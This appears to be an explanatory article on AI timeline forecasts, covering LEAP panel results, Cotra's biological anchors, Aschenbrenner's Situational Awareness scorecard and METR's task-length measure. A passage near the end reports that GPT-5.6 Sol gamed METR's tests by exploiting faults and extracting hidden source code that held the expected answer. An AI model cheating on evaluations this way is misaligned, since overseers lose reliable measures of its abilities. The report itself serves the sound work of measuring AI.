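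The panel's eighth wave, which collected forecasts about AGI, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

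The date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree this century, and there is a 20% chance that it won't. The overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 or 2058 if we treat the group's medians as one person's forecast.

This is much later than the 2042 forecast for HLMI in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, even though LEAP's definition excludes physical work and doesn't require AI to cost less than people. One possible reason is that LEAP requires AI to match an excellent professional. Another is that the system must be on sale and most of the panel must recognise it as AGI, which could take years. The wording may also have confused some readers, since a footnote in FRI's summary defines AGI differently, as AI that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

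Forecasts of the panel's opinion have already been mistaken for probabilities of the scenarios themselves. In the first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match in that year. The average expert's answer for "rapid progress" was 23%, which is a predicted share of the panel's votes, not the probability that the scenario will come true. Comments under FRI's *Introducing LEAP* record that FRI revised its report after readers pointed out the error.

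The panel's short-range forecasts have mostly been too low. In 2025 the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the score at 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of the problems that June, so the forecasts and the score may not refer to exactly the same test. But the corrections alone can't explain a score 19 points above the median expert forecast, more than three years early. About 23% of the experts had correctly expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

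LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, shows why results on small benchmarks need careful interpretation. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on its "Hard" problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the 2030 forecast within weeks. According to a reader's comment on the article, this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and four earlier models had each solved one. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025 but doesn't specify the problem set, so the two results can't be compared directly. By either figure, the panel's forecast for 2026 was far too low.

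The panel did better on the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the April 2026 survey opened, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which passed the public's forecast and came close to the other two with more than seven months left. FRI's survey stayed open for three more days, so a few panellists may have known the result when they answered.

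Panellists underestimated the share of work that AI would assist with by the end of 2025, because they were given a starting figure that was too low, but they may have overestimated how fast that share would grow. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4%, when the figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues had shown them a starting value of 2% for November 2024, so they were forecasting a doubling. A revised estimate later raised the starting value to 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the same series, the share grew by about 40%.

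FRI also asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, its forecasting benchmark. Their median answer, discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), was 2028. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), FRI had announced by July 2026 that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the benchmark. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that FRI had compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The 2028 forecast also remains open because a statistical tie does not show that AI has beaten superforecasters.

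In the survey's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the question did not resolve yes, because the models were already on the market. The resolution criteria therefore left forecasters who had expected governments to intervene soon without a score, even though they were right in substance.

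Experts have raised their estimates of AI's importance since the panel began, and superforecasters have raised theirs more. FRI asked both groups in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

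### Whose forecasts came closest

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a LEAP panellist, published his comparison of forecasters on 24 October 2026. He concludes that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He also scores his own five formal forecasts, and finds that the outcomes of three fell within his stated ranges, while the other two forecasts were much too low.

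Those two were for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. In August 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025. His forecast for METR's 80% time horizon, six hours by the end of 2026, seems to be on track. His median revenue forecast for the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may have been too optimistic. Superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together, and Todd says the two companies had already reached $100 billion in July.

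Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the next equivalent step is from 4% to 8%, and a forecast of another two points will soon be too low.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. If mathematicians accept the Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI announced in September 2026, his Brier score on that forecast will be 0.86. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted this kind of progress. Schmidt made his forecast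 in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Company leaders' forecasts are harder to score because they rarely give probabilities or say exactly what would count as the forecast coming true. In Murphy and colleagues' summary, the leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, dates that most of the study's panel rejected. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon", but gave no deadline.

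Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more specific in March 2025, when he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That had not happened across the software industry by September 2025, though coding agents did take over much of the work in 2026. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what a company leader expects in six months arrives in six to 18 months. But the rule is loose, since an event can take three times as long as predicted and still fit. Todd also chose it after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it on predictions several years ahead.

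Todd's broader conclusion, that almost everyone underestimated AI, depends on the questions he compares. By July 2026 FRI had run ten waves of LEAP with about five or six questions each, and Todd scores himself on five. Three of these are technical tests, which designers usually make hard for current models, so scores have plenty of room to rise. The comparison also has the same bias as the Olympiad question, because by October a forecast for December 2026 could already have proved too low but not yet too high.

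Results on other sets of questions are more mixed. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in measures of research output and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern about technology. The evidence for underestimation is strong for benchmark scores, mathematics and recent AI revenue, but much weaker for other measures.

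Todd includes a group of forecasts that held up. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he agreed, writing in March 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal "for a while". There has been no large effect on either so far. Murphy and colleagues cite some evidence that entry-level hiring has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, but a change of that size can go unnoticed in national employment figures. These correct forecasts are weak evidence of skill, since the no-change algorithm from the 2022 tournament would have made them too.

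LEAP's experts expect AI's effect on growth to remain modest for decades. In the tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, they forecast economic growth under a rapid-progress scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast of 5% annual growth in advanced economies in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would reach 10%.

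## Forecasts from computing power

Another way to forecast AGI is to estimate how much computation it would take to train, then work out when a developer could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra did this in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, and her median date was 2050. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used similar reasoning in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

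Both forecasts rest on the same three trends. Developers spend more on each training run, chips do more computation per dollar, and better algorithms get the same result from less computation. Researchers count computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Multiplying the three trends together gives effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms:

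effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

If effective compute is *E* today and grows by a factor of *g* each year, it will reach the amount needed to train AGI, *R*, in log(*R*/*E*) / log(*g*) years. An estimate of *R* that is ten times too high makes the forecast only one year too late if *g* is 10, and two and a half years too late if *g* is 2.5. An error in *g* matters more because it changes the length of the whole wait, which is two and a half times as long if *g* is 2.5 as it is if *g* is 10. The AI Futures Project's timelines model also uses effective compute.

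### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this as making economic growth ten times faster. Nobody knew how much computation such a system would need, so she took the human brain as proof that some amount is enough and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. There are several ways to estimate this, which she called biological anchors. The figures below come from Epoch AI's summary of her report, *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*, and assume 2020 algorithms.

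| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a human brain does between birth and age 32. The evolution anchor is the amount done by all nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had the processing power of a nematode worm.

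The other anchors assume a model that does about as much computation per second of experience as a brain. For the neural network anchors, Cotra gave this model as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as networks that do that much computation usually have. For the genome anchor, she gave it one parameter for each byte of the human genome. She then estimated how many training examples a model with that many parameters would need. The computation needed for each example depends on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The short horizon runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium from 17 minutes to 12 days, and the long from 12 days to 32 years. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her report.

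The medium-horizon anchor has the most weight, and its date can be worked out roughly by hand. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this would double every 2.5 years, reaching 4 × 10^17 in 2025. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar 2023) records that she expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, which would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP. She also assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. If they double every 2.5 years, the medium-horizon requirement falls from 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020 to 7.5 × 10^33 in 2025. That is still about 19 million times what $1 billion would buy, a gap of 24 doublings.

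After 2025 the gap closes by 1.3 doublings a year. Spending contributes 0.5, because Cotra expected it to double every two years, and falling chip prices and better algorithms contribute 0.4 each. In about 2042 spending reaches her ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, or roughly $400 billion for a single training run. It then grows only as fast as that economy. Training the model becomes affordable in about 2044.

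Cotra did this for every anchor, using a wide range of requirements around each median, and combined the weighted results. This produced a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her 2020 announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, described the numbers as "very much in flux".

### The 2022 revision

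Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, brought her median forward to 2040 and raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had previously pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. Her main reason for the change was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could help automate everything else. Coding models might learn to do this research from short tasks, which made the anchors that require less computing power more plausible.

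She also found that her 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar was almost ten times too low, because she had based it on an outdated chip and on rental prices that big companies don't pay. Correcting that alone moves the date in the worked example from 2044 to 2041.

One change, however, moved the forecast date later. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" results showed that a model of a given size should be trained on more data than researchers had thought. Cotra's method fixes the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so more data meant more computation. Some readers found the later date perverse, with reason, since the same results had shown developers how to get better models from the same computation.

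Cotra acknowledged social pressures on her estimate. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and she constantly heard that her timelines were too long but hardly ever that they were too short. She also had a reason to avoid a large revision, which would make her earlier report look less reasonable.

### How the anchors have fared

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so Cotra's dates can't be scored yet, but her assumptions about growth can. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares them with later data from Epoch AI, using a 2025 analysis by John Crox. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, even though she wrote before the boom in data centres. She greatly underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's estimate is 200%.

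Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Cotra suspected that progress would be slower on a broad goal than on a narrow test that many researchers were optimising for, so she assumed a longer halving time than theirs. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

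| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Time to halve the computation needed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption (2020) | 2–3.5 years | 1.2–1.4 times |
| Superforecasters, for image classifiers (2022) | 1.6 years | 1.5 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI (December 2022) | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Epoch AI, as used by Crox (2025) | about 7.5 months | 3 times |

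Cotra's adjustment explains less than a third of her error. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged, her estimate would still have been well below the later ones. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest of the error to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was an easy goal by 2020, and measured progress can be ten times faster on a hard task than on an easy one. This is a problem for the whole method, because the adjustment for algorithms depends on which task the researcher measures, so effective compute has no single value.

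In Crox's figures, all the trends combined make effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth that the blog attributes to Cotra. The worked example has growth of only about 2.5-fold, probably because Cotra expected spending to rise faster before 2025 than after it. If we change only algorithmic progress in that example, to threefold a year from 2020, the date moves from 2044 to 2032, though this ignores the limit Cotra placed on how far algorithms could improve. Crox made a similar correction to a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, and its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

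Astral Codex Ten treats this as a partial vindication, because the corrected model agrees with what informed people now expect. That agreement is weak evidence, since those people have seen the same trends in compute and may be wrong too. The stronger point in Cotra's favour is that she expected AI to improve steadily with computation, without a new paradigm, and since 2020 it mostly has.

Cotra's lifetime anchor was probably too low. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and growth of 10.7-fold a year for six years brings effective compute to about 10^29. That is above the anchor's median of 10^28, but AI has not yet transformed the world in Cotra's sense. The blog also rules out the shortest horizons because AI can already do tasks that take people hours, but Cotra's horizon describes how a model learns, not how long its tasks last. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next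 word can now do such tasks, which if anything supports the shorter horizons.

Cotra's model also understated the uncertainty in its inputs. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2022 that it used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress, when it should have used ranges. Ranges would have widened the forecast and probably made an early date look more likely.

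The superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did worse than Cotra on spending. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimate of the highest cost had already passed that by 2023. Hadshar put their median forecasts into Cotra's model and got a date of about 2090 for transformative AI, mainly because those forecasts had spending doubling only every 8.4 years. Their forecasts of algorithmic progress were closer than Cotra's, though for a narrower task. The superforecasters evidently didn't believe the model, since it gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with their own inputs, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly, under a definition that required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year.

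### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner measured growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. He estimated that computation was growing by about half an OOM a year and algorithmic efficiency by another half, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. Crox's later figure was similar, at 10.7.

| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
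| Computation | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

Aschenbrenner added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which he did not include in the total. A trained model may have abilities that it can't use, for example because it must answer without first working through the problem. Developers can make those abilities usable by training the model to follow instructions, letting it reason step by step or giving it tools. He expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into agents that could work like remote colleagues.

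The sum doesn't show what models will be able to do with five more OOMs, so Aschenbrenner compared models with students. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert, able to do the work of an AI researcher. This is a shaky judgement. GPT-4 knew more than any high-school student but failed at things children do easily, so its ability can't be measured in school years. Researchers have good evidence that more computation lowers a model's error at predicting text, but much less evidence about which jobs a model can do at a given error.

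Cotra's anchors show how much depends on this step, since she and Aschenbrenner could have agreed on every trend and still disagreed about 2027. On her scale, his effective compute for 2027 would be around 10^30 or 10^31 FLOP, which is at least ten times too little for her short-horizon anchor and thousands of times too little for her medium-horizon anchor.

### Scoring the essay

Nathan Delisle audited the essay's growth figures in June 2025, a year after publication, and found the predicted pace "roughly supported". Individual models were above or below the trend by up to half an order of magnitude, which is a factor of about three, or six months of growth at Aschenbrenner's rate.

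In June 2026 the maintainer of a public scorecard graded eight of the essay's claims.

| Claim | Grade, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Compute and algorithms each add about half an OOM a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards trillions of dollars | On track, ahead of the essay |
| Open-source models fade and secret algorithms give the US a lasting lead | Wrong |
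| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| AI research by AI sets off an intelligence explosion in 2027–2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Two of the three claims on track concern the money, chips and algorithms that go into AI. The claim about college graduates concerns ability, but its grade relies partly on GPT-5.4's score of about 83% on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks with clear instructions. A graduate's job involves more than such tasks. The claim about AI researchers, which made the essay famous, was still open with 18 months to go. The grader, who used Claude for much of the research and drafting, acknowledged that concrete claims are the easiest to grade, so a scorecard like this favours numerical claims over claims about strategy.

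The grader did not count the revenue forecast as a success, because Aschenbrenner had suggested about $100 billion a year and the most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. That judgment soon looked out of date, because Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July. However, the essay's figure would be harder to reach if it refers to a single company.

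The essay's wrong forecast about open models matters most for its political argument. Aschenbrenner wanted American labs to guard their algorithms and model weights as state secrets so that rivals could not catch up. By mid-2026 the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were about three to six months behind the best proprietary models and much cheaper. If rivals can download something nearly as good within months, secrecy does little more than delay them briefly. One reader objected that investors were still paying heavily for the proprietary models' lead, and the grader conceded that it was a close decision to mark the forecast of a lasting advantage "wrong". The error says little about when AGI will arrive, since models can spread quickly whether the best ones improve fast or slowly.

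### No known threshold

Both forecasts depend on *R*, the effective compute at which AGI becomes possible, but nobody knows its value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the biological anchors for this reason. He argued that the brain's use of computation is weak evidence of what a machine built on different principles would need, and that researchers would probably find a new paradigm before the dates Cotra forecast.

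Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism was directed at assumptions the report doesn't make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits. He argued that training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so a cleverer route should only bring the date forward. A reader of Cotra's announcement argued that someone who thinks data, not computation, is the bottleneck can still use the model by entering a much higher requirement.

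These replies are fair, but they make the forecast vaguer. Cotra's medians for *R* span 13 orders of magnitude, and an upper limit of 2050 is compatible with AGI in 2027. Forecasters who don't use a threshold get much later dates. Davidson also built a model that treats the history of AI research as a series of failed attempts and estimates the chance that the next one succeeds. According to Epoch AI, this model gives only a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Epoch AI's staff still trusted the anchors more. When they weighted five models, they gave the anchors half of the total weight and Davidson's model 28%.

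Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to challenge the assumptions of compute-based models, as happens in climate science, because the models' central estimates now fall in the 2030s and influence investment. Forecasters will also be able to check the upper limit of Cotra's range of compute requirements against events. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would pass her long-horizon anchor in about 2034, and if AI had not transformed the economy by then, her range would look too low. However, spending can't grow at its recent rate indefinitely, so effective compute may not pass the anchor until much later.

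## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

METR extrapolates the length of tasks AI can complete, whereas forecasters who extrapolate the compute that goes into AI then have to guess what the resulting systems will be able to do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, AI would become able to complete many software tasks that take a person a month sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

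### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster. Software scores every answer.

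METR measured how long the tasks take people using more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeded in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where nobody succeeded, METR estimated the length.

Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

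*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, *h* is about 12 hours and *β* about 0.6, so its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

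A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. The model is usually much faster than people at the tasks it can do, and its chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

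The last step is to plot the models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues estimated at 207 days.

### The revisions of 2026

METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 in January, increasing the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models released since 2024, mostly because the tasks changed. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

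In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had made the fitted curves too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

### From 16 hours to a month of work

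Kwa and colleagues chose a working month, or 167 hours, as their target partly because new employees start to become useful after about a month. They also cited the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts who have a month to do a task could found companies and make scientific discoveries.

Getting from 16 hours to 167 hours, or a month of work, takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. The wait is that number multiplied by the doubling time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. The table counts the wait from March 2026. Its last column uses Mythos' 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, which is 5.8 doublings short of a month of work.

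| Trend | Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 (10 months) | August 2027 (17 months) |
| Rate quoted in late 2026 | 4 months | April 2027 (13.5 months) | February 2028 (23 months) |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 (14.5 months) | April 2028 (25 months) |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019–2025 | 207 days | February 2028 (23 months) | June 2029 (39 months) |

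The choice of trend window therefore moves the date by 13 months at 50% success and by 22 months at 80%. An error in the starting point affects the date less. If Mythos' true horizon was only eight hours, the date is one doubling later, which adds three months on the fastest trend and seven on the slowest.

There are reasons to distrust both ends of the table. The long window gives equal weight to models built before developers began training them to carry out long series of actions. Kwa and colleagues suggest this training may explain the faster growth since 2024, but they warn that it may give a one-off boost, after which growth would slow, and that developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the same rate. However, growth could speed up if AI takes over much of AI research.

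The short windows may also exaggerate the pace for a statistical reason. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes in February 2025, so the best models passed through the easier range between those dates.

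### How the 2025 trend has fared

The forecast of month-long tasks can't be scored yet, but the trend behind it can. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and doubling every 207 days would raise that to about 3.8 hours by March 2026. METR's figure for Mythos was at least 16 hours, more than four times as long. The trend would not have reached 16 hours until about June 2027. The time horizon doubled at least 2.1 times as fast as the trend predicted.

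Neither uncertainty in the trend nor the change of task set accounts for the miss. METR's 95% interval for the long-run doubling time on the old tasks was 162 to 223 days, and even a doubling time of 162 days gives a horizon of only 5.4 hours. Changing the task set raised the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the most recent model METR ran on both sets, by only 11%.

The Mythos figure is only a lower bound at the edge of what METR can measure, so Opus 4.6 is a better check. The 207-day trend gives a little over three hours for its release date, but METR's estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes. METR also made several less favourable calculations that left out the publicly available tasks and corrected for errors in the task lengths. The lowest result was still slightly above five hours, so the best models were ahead of the trend, though perhaps by much less than in the headline estimates.

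Kwa and colleagues had reported the faster recent trend themselves. Using only models from 2024, they found a doubling time of about three months, which would have meant tasks of roughly 21 hours by March 2026. They put little trust in this estimate because it rested on so few models. They did write that AI could complete month-long tasks in 2027, or even late 2026, if the 2024–2025 trend continued, but most readers remember the seven-month doubling time.

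In a January 2026 list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) published one main author's view that the paper "did well" on the long-run slope. METR also reported there that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months. The paper correctly predicted continued exponential growth, but its main estimate of the rate was about half the rate that followed.

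### Why the measure is near its limit

METR has few tasks long enough to test the best models. None takes more than 30 hours, and METR has timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* points out a similar shortage in the original set, where only 14 tasks had estimated lengths of one to four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025.

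A few results can therefore change a horizon substantially. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed its high scores on a few machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. If METR changes all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to nine. Those failures had made the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. There are also no tasks longer than 30 hours whose results could lower the curve at that end.

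The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. AI wrote nearly all the code for this analysis. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had assigned its more skilled people to the harder tasks, which would distort the growth rate too.

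In June 2026, cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made its time horizon almost impossible to determine (METR, 2026). The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
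| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The top and bottom rows differ by 4.6 doublings, more than the 3.4 between 16 hours and a working month (167 hours). Depending on one scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was either behind Mythos or already past 167 hours. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

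METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did much worse where the work required judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

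### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

This weakness matters because most jobs contain a lot of work that no program can score. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a Second Thoughts blog post responding to the 2025 paper, objected that METR's tasks were isolated projects with clear goals, from fields where AI was already strong. It also argued that AI might improve more slowly at other work, just as wind turbines have fallen in price more slowly than solar panels.

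Kwa and colleagues had looked for such a difference by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear success criteria or a changing environment. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. On tasks shorter than an hour, though, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the tidier half. This is some evidence that AI improves at similar rates on both, but even the messier tasks weren't very messy. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

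METR later found exponential growth in other fields too, from very different starting points. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. If both grow at the same rate, computer use would lag software by about two years if horizons double every four months, or by three to four years if they double every 207 days.

Even within software, the human times measure how long tasks take people who are new to a project. On a few real problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a contractor 81 minutes and a maintainer 5 minutes. If these ratios held for longer tasks, work that takes an outsider 16 hours might take an experienced employee one to three hours.

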